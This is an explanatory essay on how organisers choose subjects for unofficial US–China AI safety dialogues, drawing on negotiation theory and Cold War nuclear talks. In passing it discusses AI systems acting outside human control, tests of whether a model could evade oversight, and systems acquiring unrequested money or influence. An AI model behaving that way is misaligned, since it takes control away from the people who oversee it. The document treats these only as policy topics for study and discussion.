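# Choosing the Agenda for AI Safety Talks Between Rival States

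## Unofficial AI talks between rival states and how their agendas are set

Unofficial AI talks are closed meetings at which scientists, scholars and former officials from rival states discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The participants cannot bind their governments. Soviet and Western scientists held similar talks on nuclear arms control at the Pugwash Conferences from 1957. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise AI talks, draws on that record.

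Organisers can't cover everything in a few days of talks, so they have to choose. Some subjects, such as the danger that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon, appear in many proposals. Others, most obviously American limits on chip sales to China, tend to stay off the agenda even though at least one government cares about them a great deal. The main questions are which subjects leave two rivals room to agree, why organisers so often leave out export controls, Taiwan and military uses, and what they lose by doing so. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and China. Guest and colleagues argue for concentrating on that pair because both countries are among the leaders in building powerful AI systems, and because their relationship is so strained that cooperation is unlikely to arise by default. Talks between China and Europe offer some comparison.

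### Who is in the room

Diplomats sort talks into numbered tracks according to who attends. Track I means official talks between governments. American and Chinese envoys held their first Track I meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. AP's *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (2024) described it in advance as an opening exchange of views.

Track II talks are unofficial talks between private citizens. American and Chinese experts met in Thailand at about the same time as the Geneva meeting, for the latest round of a series that had been discussing AI for several years. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) gives an unusually detailed account of the round, based on interviews with two American participants, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI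 Center.

Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but some serving officials attend alongside private citizens. On 25 August 2026, Chinese government agencies and think tanks met in Beijing with an American group that included the Asia Society, a New York non-profit. The programme covered AI, trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

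These labels are less clear-cut in practice. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts, and warn that this may limit what the Chinese side can say. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the Chinese host of several dialogues, also does research for the foreign ministry and other ministries. The Americans had government contacts too. Before flying to Thailand, their team met Pentagon officials to go over its plans, and it intended to report back afterwards. Participants in unofficial talks have no authority to commit anyone, but they may be close to people who do.

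### What private citizens can do that officials can't

The participants' lack of authority is useful because a retired diplomat can suggest an idea without committing anyone. If a serving diplomat suggested it, the other side would reasonably ask whether it was now that government's position. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in one of these dialogues, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that Track II explores ideas for where policies might overlap, while governments keep "total deniability" about the results. They can use some of the ideas or none. Edelman adds that unofficial participants can also give the talks more time, since officials rarely have a hundred hours to spend on one dialogue.

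It is harder to establish how much of this reaches governments. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the list for the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023 without earlier Track II work, because officials first had to get comfortable with the subject. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, likewise credits statements from unofficial talks with informing later official negotiations. Participants have an interest in believing this, and there is no way to test what would have happened in 2023 without the talks. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* makes a more cautious claim, that both sides worked discreetly, partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly.

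Analysts also disagree about which subjects belong in which track. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) would send the less sensitive exchanges to Track II and leave the rest to governments. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) proposes a similar division, in which governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and how to keep models that have them from non-state actors, while unofficial talks take up new approaches to safety. But *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) lists the freedom to discuss sensitive issues as an advantage of Track II, and an article in China-US Focus predicts that the most productive talks on military AI will continue to take place there.

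Much of this seems to depend on whether a subject is sensitive because it is secret or because governments find it awkward to discuss. Track II (unofficial) talks suit awkward subjects much better than secret ones. A retired general, for example, can say a good deal about the behaviour of autonomous weapons without revealing anything classified, but private citizens should not exchange the detailed results of a weapons-related test. Some subjects are both secret and awkward, and for those, choosing between official and unofficial talks resolves little.

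### How many dialogues there are

There are few unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. The newest available count is twelve Track II dialogues, a figure that Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing in September 2026, takes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Concordia AI's May 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, counted eight Track 1.5 and Track II dialogues focused on AI since 2022. Only two of them concentrated on the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. By comparison, the United States and China alone had more than forty unofficial dialogues on all subjects. The counts of eight and twelve may use different criteria, so the increase is weak evidence of growth.

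The main ones are these:

- The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019.
- The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought leading Chinese and Western AI scientists together since October 2023; China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) lists five sessions, from Ditchley Park in England to London.
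- The Safe AI Forum, the American organisation that convenes those scientists, also met scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare the two countries' domestic rules for frontier AI.
- CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation body, held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, which CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises.
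- The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund convene a broader dialogue on the digital economy, which reached its eighth round in October 2025.

The choice of participants partly determines the agenda. Xu and Sun observe that most participants in AI dialogues come from foreign policy and the military, with few industry representatives or technical experts, and they worry that this pulls the discussion towards geopolitics. *The State of AI Safety in China* notes the same imbalance and names specialists in biosecurity and cybersecurity among those in short supply. Without biologists, participants can agree that AI-designed pathogens are alarming but will struggle to say what should be done about them.

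### From proposal to published text

Both sides propose subjects, and the list usually grows from one round to the next. In the series that met in Thailand, one participant suggested AI as a topic around 2018. By about 2020 the group was working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It then moved to the testing of military AI, and in 2024 it was planning a new theme on generative AI and chemical and biological weapons. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that the technology prompted the new theme, since tools for designing biological molecules were already available. The agenda of the China–Europe meetings also grew in stages. Participants began by sorting risks into categories, then worked through imagined incidents at sea and on land, and only then discussed measures to build confidence between militaries.

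Who proposes a subject can affect whether the other side welcomes it. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to let participants feel that they are "co-creating" the results, even if the organisers bring their own list. In the official talks, China's part in setting the terms is already a concern. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, complains that Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda for the renewed government dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, wants exchanges on testing methods but says China would not accept a passive role in assessment frameworks that Washington alone had defined.

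Because attendance is voluntary, either delegation can informally veto a subject by declining to discuss it, and organisers often anticipate this and leave the subject out. Guest and colleagues recommend a narrow scope because, they argue, a meeting about every possible harm from AI would treat each one superficially. They also suggest that facilitators ask participants to set aside wider disputes about the US–China relationship, but they admit that this is a difficult trade-off because those disputes are important. Their advice rests largely on analogous events and on handbooks about violent conflicts, and they say they have limited experience of AI safety dialogues themselves. The advice is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it yet.

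Agreeing on wording takes longer than an outsider might expect. Shanahan recalled that the two delegations in the series that met in Thailand misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in print. Where an American would say "system", the Chinese text might have a word that translates as "platform". *The State of AI Safety in China* explains that a single Chinese term covers both AI safety, which concerns the harm a system may do, and AI security, which concerns attacks on the system. Two delegations could therefore agree to discuss "AI safety" and prepare papers on different subjects. Brookings and CISS responded to such difficulties with a glossary, first published in August 2024, that sets American and Chinese definitions side by side without trying to merge them. This work matters, according to Kimmel, because an agreement carries little weight if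 the parties define its terms differently.

Finally, organisers must decide what outsiders may learn. Many use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Guest and colleagues also recommend that organisers consider a public summary, because it shows each country that experts in the other are worried too. Practice varies widely. The digital economy dialogue held its discussions off the record and then issued the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which lists the delegates. CISS published a short account of the China–Europe meetings that names no individual expert. An agreed text can only contain what both delegations will accept in public, so published documents probably understate the range of the discussions.

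### The subjects that organisers usually propose

Four subjects recur. One is *loss of control*, meaning an AI system acting outside human control in a way that people cannot readily stop or reverse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, written after an American group went to China to discuss this risk, describes systems "too autonomous and too capable for humans to reliably oversee and correct". It also cites a standing effort within the Trump administration to monitor risks that include runaway systems. In July 2026, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain always under human control. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) judged in August that proposals framed around loss of control were unlikely to win support from Chinese authorities, whose main concern was politically sensitive content. That judgement may already be out of date,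 because in September the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk.

*Non-state misuse* is the harmful use of AI by terrorists, criminals or other non-government actors. Each government has reason to care because a model built in one country can do damage in the other. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes this point and also mentions Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning about AI-enabled attacks on American banks. Xiao calls non-state misuse perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation, and cites a Chinese-hosted conference statement urging joint work against terrorist and criminal abuse of AI.

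*Evaluation methods* are ways of testing what a model can do. Most proposals are about dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. According to Xiao, the United States made testing frontier models part of its national security policy in June 2026. AI Safety in China reported that the head of a new Chinese AI standards group has called for countries to explore recognising one another's test results.

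*Verification* covers technical and inspection methods for checking claims about AI systems or compliance with an agreement. Americans care because past promises have been hard to enforce. Kimmel recalls the 2015 pledge by both governments not to support commercial cyber theft, which depended on judging the other side's intent. Chinese officials hesitate to offer the transparency that arms control requires, and Kimmel thinks they may read ambitious proposals as a covert way to contain China's rise.

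### The subjects that organisers often leave out

*Export controls* are government limits on selling or transferring goods and technology abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips. Supporters in Washington see them as a way to preserve the American lead in AI, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back and wants them lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends keeping them out of government talks on AI risk, and Kimmel would leave them to the economic channels that already handle them. China also has new export controls of its own on AI, which AI Safety in China was explaining by October 2026.

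*Taiwan* is a self-governing island that Beijing claims and Washington supplies with arms. China sees the issue as a matter of sovereignty, while the United States is concerned with the security of a partner and the balance of power in Asia. Leaving Taiwan off an agenda only partly protects talks from the dispute. Kimmel notes that China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island in 2022.

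*Military uses* include AI in weapons, target selection and advice to commanders. Both governments want the advantage, and both have reason to fear that the other will mistake a malfunction for an attack. Guest and colleagues suggest avoiding the subject because people often treat national security as zero-sum, but their advice is for meetings of mainly technical people about AI accidents. The Thailand and China–Europe meetings both focused on military AI, and their organisers invited people who could discuss it.

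## The case for leaving hard subjects out, and its predicted costs

Organisers who keep chip controls or Taiwan off an agenda are assuming that including a subject on which rivals cannot agree will prevent agreement on subjects where they otherwise could. This is sometimes true, but the scholars who worked out when it is true also described cases in which removing a hard subject makes agreement impossible.

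### How the list of subjects changes a bargain

*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the list of issues as something the parties choose, though scholars of negotiation often take it as given, and examines what happens when the parties add or remove an issue. The key concept is the *zone of possible agreement*, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. If the zone is empty, good diplomacy won't help, so Sebenius and Singh, writing later about the Iranian nuclear talks, ask whether any acceptable deal exists before they ask how to reach one.

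Adding or removing an issue can create, enlarge, shrink or destroy a zone of agreement. Removing a subject makes room for agreement when one side would lose more on that subject than it gains on everything else, but reduces that room when one side would have used the subject to compensate the other. Governments rarely pay each other cash for concessions, so the compensation usually has to be a concession on something else. Sebenius adds that extra issues make talks more complex and require information that negotiators may not have, which is a fair argument for short agendas at short meetings.

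*Issue linkage*, tying agreement on one subject to agreement on another, has a bad reputation partly because governments so often use it to apply pressure. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most well-known cases a country was trying to extend its power in one area into others. President Nixon, for instance, got Japan to accept an unwelcome textile deal by linking it to the return of Okinawa, which the United States then occupied. Tollison and Willett pointed out that linkage can also work like ordinary trade, with each side giving up what it values less for what it values more.

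There is some evidence that linking issues helps states reach agreement. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) compared European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945 that included an offer of trade concessions with similar ones that didn't. The offers substantially raised the chance of agreement. The data included failed negotiations, which matters because a study of signed treaties alone can't show what made signing more likely. But these governments were already considering an alliance, so the same offer may not work as well between the United States and China.

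Linkage also affects whether an agreement lasts. No court enforces bargains between great powers, so each side keeps its word mainly because it would lose the other's cooperation if it cheated. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* shows that when two issues are separable and this threat is stronger than one agreement needs, linking them lets governments use the excess to protect the other. Linkage helps even more when the issues are substitutes, meaning that each partly makes up for the lack of the other, because losing both at once is then especially painful. When they are complements, and each is worth little without the other, linkage makes cooperation harder. It isn't obvious which description fits verification and chip policy, since some ways of verifying AI agreements depend on data about the chips. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations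 (2001)*, which models countries connected by trade and cross-border pollution, also finds that the effects of requiring them to settle several issues together vary from case to case. Theory therefore doesn't support a general rule for widening or narrowing an agenda.

### An invented example

The same subject can both block an agreement and make one possible, as an example with made-up numbers shows. The pair (US, China) gives each side's gain from a deal. Refusal is worth 0 to both, so each government accepts anything above 0 and rejects anything below it.

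| Proposal | US | China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation against misuse | 3 | 3 | Both accept |
| Misuse cooperation plus broad chip relief | −2 | 7 | US refuses |
| Verification | 4 | −1 | China refuses |
| Verification plus limited chip relief | 2 | 3 | Both accept |

Cooperation against misuse is worth 3 to each side, so both would accept it on its own. Suppose China then asks to add broad relief from American chip controls, worth −5 to the United States and 4 to China. The package is now worth −2 to the United States and 7 to China, so Washington rejects it, and both sides lose the misuse agreement they could have had. Organisers leave chips out to avoid this outcome, and in this case they are right.

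China rejects verification on its own, at (4, −1), because inspection exposes more than it protects. Limited chip relief, at (−2, 4), would also fail on its own, since the United States would get nothing in return. Together they come to (2, 3), and both governments sign. An organiser who removed the chips heading from the agenda would avoid the broad demand that makes the misuse agreement fail, but would also lose the only available concession that could persuade China to accept verification.

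Verification could instead be tied to misuse, but China would accept that package only if the United States credibly refused to cooperate against terrorists without verification. Both sides would gain from the package, which is worth 7 to the United States and 2 to China, but China gets 3 from misuse cooperation alone. This linkage is a form of pressure, and if the threat fails, both sides lose a misuse agreement that neither objected to.

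The example also assumes that each side knows the other's numbers. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, gives a reason why a narrow agenda makes those numbers harder to discover. In his model of a crisis, one state announces what it would fight for and the other decides what to concede. Exaggerating carries no direct penalty, so with a single issue in dispute the first state will call it vital whether or not it is, and the second learns nothing. With two issues, a state can say that it cares about the first and not the second. The listener will then stand firm on the second issue, and because the speaker gives up the chance of a concession there, its claim about the first is believable. In Trager's numerical example, this statement raises the listener's estimate that its rival would fight over the first issue from 60% to 100%. The chance that the listener concedes that issue alone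 rises from 42% to 100%.

Trager models a threat of war, although he notes that the same model can describe offers that one side accepts or declines. If the model also applies to AI talks, a delegation that may discuss only misuse cannot show what it would give up to get something else. However, Trager also cites the political scientist James Morrow, who argued in 1992 that a state that offers to link issues may look weak as well as flexible, and so invite tougher demands. That risk is smaller in unofficial talks, where no offer binds a government.

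### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

So far each government has been assumed to care only about its own gains, but rivals may also care about each other's. This is the subject of the *relative-gains* debate in international relations. Realists, including Joseph Grieco in a 1988 critique of liberal theories of cooperation, argued that a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if its partner would gain more, because the partner could later use the advantage against it. The liberals they were criticizing held that states mainly want to do better for themselves and that fear of cheating is the main obstacle to cooperation.

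To add this worry to the example, suppose a government values a deal at its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its rival's gain exceeds its own, where *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. Misuse cooperation at (3, 3) is still worth 3 to each side, whatever *k* is. The package of verification and limited chip relief, at (2, 3), is now worth 2 − *k* to the United States, which refuses it if *k* is greater than 2. A strong concern with relative gains therefore pushes the agenda towards subjects that benefit both sides about equally, and it can block a trade that would have benefited both.

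*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes this worry as it applies to AI. A state that leads in AI, or believes it does, may decline to cooperate on safety because the work would help its rival catch up. Chip controls are the clearest case, since almost any easing would erode the lead they are meant to protect. By contrast, stopping a terrorist from making a pathogen gives neither country much of an edge over the other. For the most competitive subjects, then, the worry about relative gains is a better argument for exclusion than the general claim that hard topics make it harder to agree on easy ones.

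### Why rivals cooperate on dangerous technology at all

Rivals have cooperated on strategic technology before, and Bucknall and colleagues list some of the reasons. Some risks are too large for one government to manage alone. Criminals move money across borders, for example, and the United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Governments may also fear that an accident or a misreading will start a war neither side wants. And some projects are too expensive to pursue alone, which is why the American and Russian space agencies shared the International Space Station.

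Fear of accidents can lead a government to share safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It did not need a concession in return, because Americans were safer if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by mistake. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. This is harder with AI, where a safety method may reveal a good deal about the system it protects.

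The Open Skies Treaty addressed uncertainty about what the other side's forces were doing by letting members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed types of sensor over one another's territory. The observed country could inspect the plane beforehand to check that it carried no weapons and no better cameras than the treaty allowed, or could insist on supplying the aircraft. These rules made a very intrusive arrangement tolerable without requiring members to settle their other disputes. But the rules could not protect the treaty from those disputes forever. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

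Shared cost seems less relevant to AI safety, since the leading companies can pay for their own research and have commercial reasons to keep some of it private. The other two reasons apply well. But Bucknall and colleagues offer these cases as illustrations, chosen from cooperation that happened. The cases show that rivals sometimes cooperate on a technical matter, but they are weak evidence that rivals should begin with one.

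### What happened when scientists went first

The nuclear test ban negotiations are a much better test, because President Eisenhower deliberately put the technical questions first. The United States had long insisted that controls must come before any arms agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* recounts that in 1958 Eisenhower refused to open political talks until scientists had agreed on a way to monitor a ban. He argued that once the practical details were worked out, a political agreement could take effect soon after it was signed. Khrushchev objected that technical experts could not solve political problems, but he gave way a month later.

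The plan worked at first. Experts from eight countries held thirty sessions in Geneva in July and August 1958 and concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was feasible. Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October. But the experts had based their estimates for underground explosions on seismic measurements from one small American test, code-named Rainier. The United States set off several more underground explosions in October, and its seismologists concluded from the new data that small explosions would be considerably harder to detect than the Geneva report had estimated.

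When the scientists met again in late 1959, they argued about almost everything. Soviet delegates criticized the American seismograph. American delegates presented a theory that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300, and the Soviets replied that a cavity might make the signal stronger. The most consequential disagreement was over how to estimate an explosion's seismic magnitude from its yield. For an explosion of *Y* kilotons, the Americans estimated the magnitude as 3.65 + log *Y*, and the Soviets as 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. At one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2.

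That gap of about half a magnitude mattered greatly to inspectors, who would have to distinguish explosions from earthquakes of similar size, because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that about 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. The conference ended without agreement.

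The scientists do not appear to have been taking orders. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American instructions did not tell anyone to stress disagreement. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported arms control, defended the muffling theory even though it damaged the case for a ban. Yet every scientist's position matched his nationality. The data were uncertain enough for honest people to read them in the way that suited their government, so the political dispute that the organisers had kept off the agenda returned as a dispute about statistics. Something similar is likely to happen in AI talks over tests of dangerous capabilities, where the evidence is at least as uncertain.

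The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both the United States and the Soviet Union, and in 1963 they finally reached a treaty by leaving out underground nuclear tests and banning those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. As Sebenius's theory predicts, removing the hard issue made agreement possible, but both countries went on testing underground.

### What the unofficial meetings added

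The 1958 and 1959 experts were on official delegations, whereas the Pugwash Conferences, whose first meeting drew 22 scientists, are closer to today's Track II talks. Pugwash too worked hard to keep certain disputes out of its meetings. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, describe how the philosopher Bertrand Russell insisted that the meetings appear politically neutral, and how scientists attended as individuals. The organisers later broke with their first funder, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, because the American public regarded him as pro-Soviet. According to Sachse, a 1960 press report finally prompted the break. In it, Eaton said that the next meeting would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit physicists from Communist China. The three American members of the organising committee reacted more strongly than officials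 in Washington did.

Pugwash was neutral, but it discussed more than physics. By 1964 it had study groups on European security and biological weapons. Its best-known contribution to the test ban was technical. At a 1962 meeting, American and Soviet scientists came up with "black boxes", sealed sets of instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely. British Pugwash (2025) describes this idea and says that the conferences are widely credited with laying foundations for several treaties, including the 1963 test ban. But seismic monitoring matters most for underground explosions, which the 1963 treaty didn't ban. If Pugwash helped to bring that treaty about, the black boxes were probably not the main reason.

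Historians are more guarded about how much credit Pugwash deserves. Kraft and colleagues think it arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly, but they stress that this is hard to judge because the work was informal and many of the records remain classified. They also note that the historian Matthew Evangelista has traced a role for Pugwash in preparing the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Urban Institute, an American research organisation, was more confident. In a literature review, it found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played a key part in the treaties of 1963 and 1972. The review was funded by a grant that Karnofsky (2019) announced in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*.

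There was also strong public pressure against testing. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the crew and setting off a worldwide campaign to end the tests. A presentation from Pugwash itself (2025) uses the 1963 treaty to argue that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. It is hard to separate the effect of a few private meetings from that of a global protest movement, and the missile crisis makes it harder.

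Scientists took up verification again in the 1980s. The American and Soviet academies of sciences held arms control talks, and the Soviet academy let a private American group install seismometers near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements. But relations between the two countries had improved a great deal by then, so both governments were willing to use the technical work.

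The history of American exchanges with China supports the same conclusion. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recounts that the US National Academy of Sciences tried to revive contact in 1963 and helped to launch a committee to do so in 1966. These efforts achieved little until President Nixon went to Beijing in 1972. After that, about five delegations a year travelled in each direction, though the two sides disagreed deeply about how many there should be and what they should discuss. In 1978 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, proposed joint work in fields from agriculture to space science. Full diplomatic relations followed in January 1979.

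Hecker cites the historian Pete Millwood's argument that scientific cooperation was a catalyst for those relations. The dates are consistent with this, but they also show that politics held up scientific cooperation for six years. The governments addressed Taiwan when they normalised relations, with the United States recognising Beijing and cutting its official ties with the island. The scientists could set the subject aside because diplomats were dealing with it elsewhere.

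### What exclusion is likely to cost

One drawback is that the agreements will tend to be small. If every item has to benefit both sides on its own, most of the items that survive will be ones that neither government minds very much. Organisers answer that they are only postponing the harder subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander, for example, would allow the official dialogue to cover red lines and restrictions on releasing models once a gradual process has restored a minimum of trust.

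Leaving hard subjects for later is reasonable when the obstacle is distrust. For instance, part of China's objection to verification may be fear of spying, which familiarity could reduce. The delay won't help much if Beijing understands the proposal and simply dislikes it. AI systems also change much too quickly for the second step to take as long as it did with the nuclear test ban. After the 1963 treaty, the superpowers took eleven years to agree on a limit for underground tests, and that limit, 150 kilotons, was about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

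A narrow agenda also leaves negotiators with little to trade. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the government talks to aim for agreements that would constrain Chinese AI development and, to a lesser degree, American capabilities, but he wants export controls kept out of the talks. Beijing might find mutual limits attractive enough on their own, but if it doesn't, the American delegation will have little else to offer.

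The usual reply is to use separate channels. Trade negotiators can handle export controls while AI experts discuss safety, and leaders who oversee both can make a trade between them if they want one. *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* offers some theoretical support, finding that handing complementary issues to independent agencies can work better than linking them. But separate channels only preserve the possibility of a trade if somebody considers them together. Unofficial participants could help by exploring packages that officials can't yet mention, and some dialogues have discussed chips. MacCarthy and Schonander say that Washington should not even contemplate offering more powerful chips in return for Chinese limits on open-weight models, so they would accept the lack of bargaining material.

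Another possible cost is that China will suspect "safety" is a pretext for containment. A Chinese expert who hears Americans propose restraints on powerful models, but is not allowed to mention American restraints on chips, has some reason for that suspicion. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to react this way if the United States uses the talks to press for limits on China's open-weight models. They think China would see such limits as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry.

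Their remedy is what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls "parallel" discussion and action. Each side describes the risks it sees and the precautions it takes, and neither makes its precautions conditional on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statements by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They say each government already favoured that policy for its own reasons, and the two had only to negotiate when and how to announce it.

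Parallel action reduces the suspicion because nobody is asking China to give anything up. For the same reason, it can't produce much that the two governments wouldn't have done separately. Exchanging methods may still change what each government wants to do, and one that learns of a better test may well adopt it. But in the invented example, parallel action produces cooperation against misuse and leaves verification at (4, −1), which China still refuses.

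Finally, keeping a dispute off the agenda does not protect the talks if it flares up elsewhere. The scientists' conference that became Pugwash was originally planned for Delhi in December 1956. According to The Caravan, an Indian magazine, the organisers cancelled it after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, neither of which was related to the programme. China likewise suspended several official dialogues in 2022 because of a dispute over Taiwan. Discussing Taiwan beforehand might not have prevented the suspension, but participants could at least have agreed on which contacts to keep open during a crisis.

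The organisers' best reply here is that unofficial channels can continue when official ones close. The United States and China no longer engage officially on nuclear security, yet NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that experts from the two countries met near Beijing on 28 and 29 July 2026 to discuss it. The dialogue has held several meetings since 2018. NTI acknowledges that almost any diplomatic event between the two countries can turn into a contest over something unrelated, and argues that this makes the private talks more useful. The talks preserve expertise and personal contacts, but until official engagement resumes, any joint measure the experts devise will have to wait for governments to take it up.

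## Screening subjects for what the discussion would give away

Organisers might leave a subject out because bargaining theory suggests that governments would never agree on it. Another reason is that discussing the subject could do harm, even if nobody proposes an agreement. A researcher who explains how her laboratory tests a model for knowledge of pathogens may help the other side test its own models. She may also reveal what her laboratory's model can do, or how to make a model more capable.

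Two groups of researchers have sorted subjects by this kind of harm. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) considers what people might say in unofficial talks. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) considered what rivals might risk by doing safety research together. Both found plenty of subjects that rivals could safely take up, but they drew the boundaries in different places.

### What a conversation can leak

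Guest, who also co-wrote the guide for organisers, and Williams worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They looked for subjects that would avoid two harms. *Proliferation* means spreading information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities, for example by explaining a new training technique. Dual-use capabilities serve both harmless and harmful ends, as writing sophisticated code does, since code can be used for cyberattacks. *Unintended capabilities disclosure* means revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced its AI is. Letting slip that an unreleased model is very good at breaking into networks would be disclosure, even if the listener learned nothing about how to build one.

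Disclosure can hurt a country in several ways. A rival that learns of its strength in AI-enabled cyber defence may invest in better attacks, or in plans that don't depend on hacking. If the rival learns that the AI running some critical infrastructure is fragile, it knows where to strike. A rival that knows exactly what it faces may also act more boldly. Guest and Williams are less sure that disclosure would speed up the race to build advanced AI. They cite two formal models of such races. Disclosure makes the race more dangerous in the older model, but in the newer one only if a small lead greatly improves a country's chance of winning.

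People can also disclose things by accident. If a participant mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a particular danger, others may conclude that the models are close to posing it. They may draw a similar conclusion about a delegation that keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons. The conclusion could be wrong, but the delegation can't easily correct it without saying more. Organisers therefore have a reason to propose sensitive items themselves and base them on published research, so that neither side has to explain its interest.

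### Seven themes, each with a riskier side

Guest and Williams grouped the lower-risk subjects into seven themes. They also described how the discussion of each theme could go wrong.

| Theme | Lower-risk subjects | Riskier subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' practices | Lessons from risk assessments, outside audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
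| National rules | Lessons from regulation, such as whether to have one regulator or several | Urgent risks that participants know about from unreleased models |
| International rules | New institutions, agreements and red lines | Unpublished experiments that show which capabilities may come next |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Norms for publishing research; a possible inspection agency | How a developer protects its models from theft |
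| Details of the risks | Published research on how accidents or misuse could happen | Safety problems in unreleased models |
| Technical safety methods | Methods that do little to make AI more capable | Better ways to use human feedback in training |
| Evaluations | Rules for auditors; tests of whether a model could evade oversight | Tests for offensive capabilities |

In most rows, participants stay on the safer side by sticking to public information. This rule is easy to follow, but it removes some of the reason to meet, since anyone can read published research at home. Guest and Williams acknowledge that several of these discussions would be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased systems. A meeting can still create common knowledge. Each side learns that the other has read the same research and is worried by it, which may correct a belief that the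 other is reckless.

The row on technical safety methods depends on *capability externalities*, the extent to which a safety technique also makes AI systems more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This makes the model less likely to behave harmfully, but also better at doing what its user wants, even if the user is a military hacker. These effects can be hard to foresee. Guest and Williams note that research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

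They recommend three areas where the side effects should be small:

- *Multi-agent safety* tries to prevent accidents when AI systems interact. Even simple trading programs caused real damage this way in the "flash crash" of 2010. Neither country can fix the problem alone if the systems belong to both.
- *Power aversion* aims to stop AI systems from acquiring money or influence that nobody told them to acquire. It may make a system less useful for some tasks, so a rival gains little military advantage from learning about it.
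- *Anomaly detection* flags unusual behaviour or unfamiliar inputs. It can slow a system down with false alarms.

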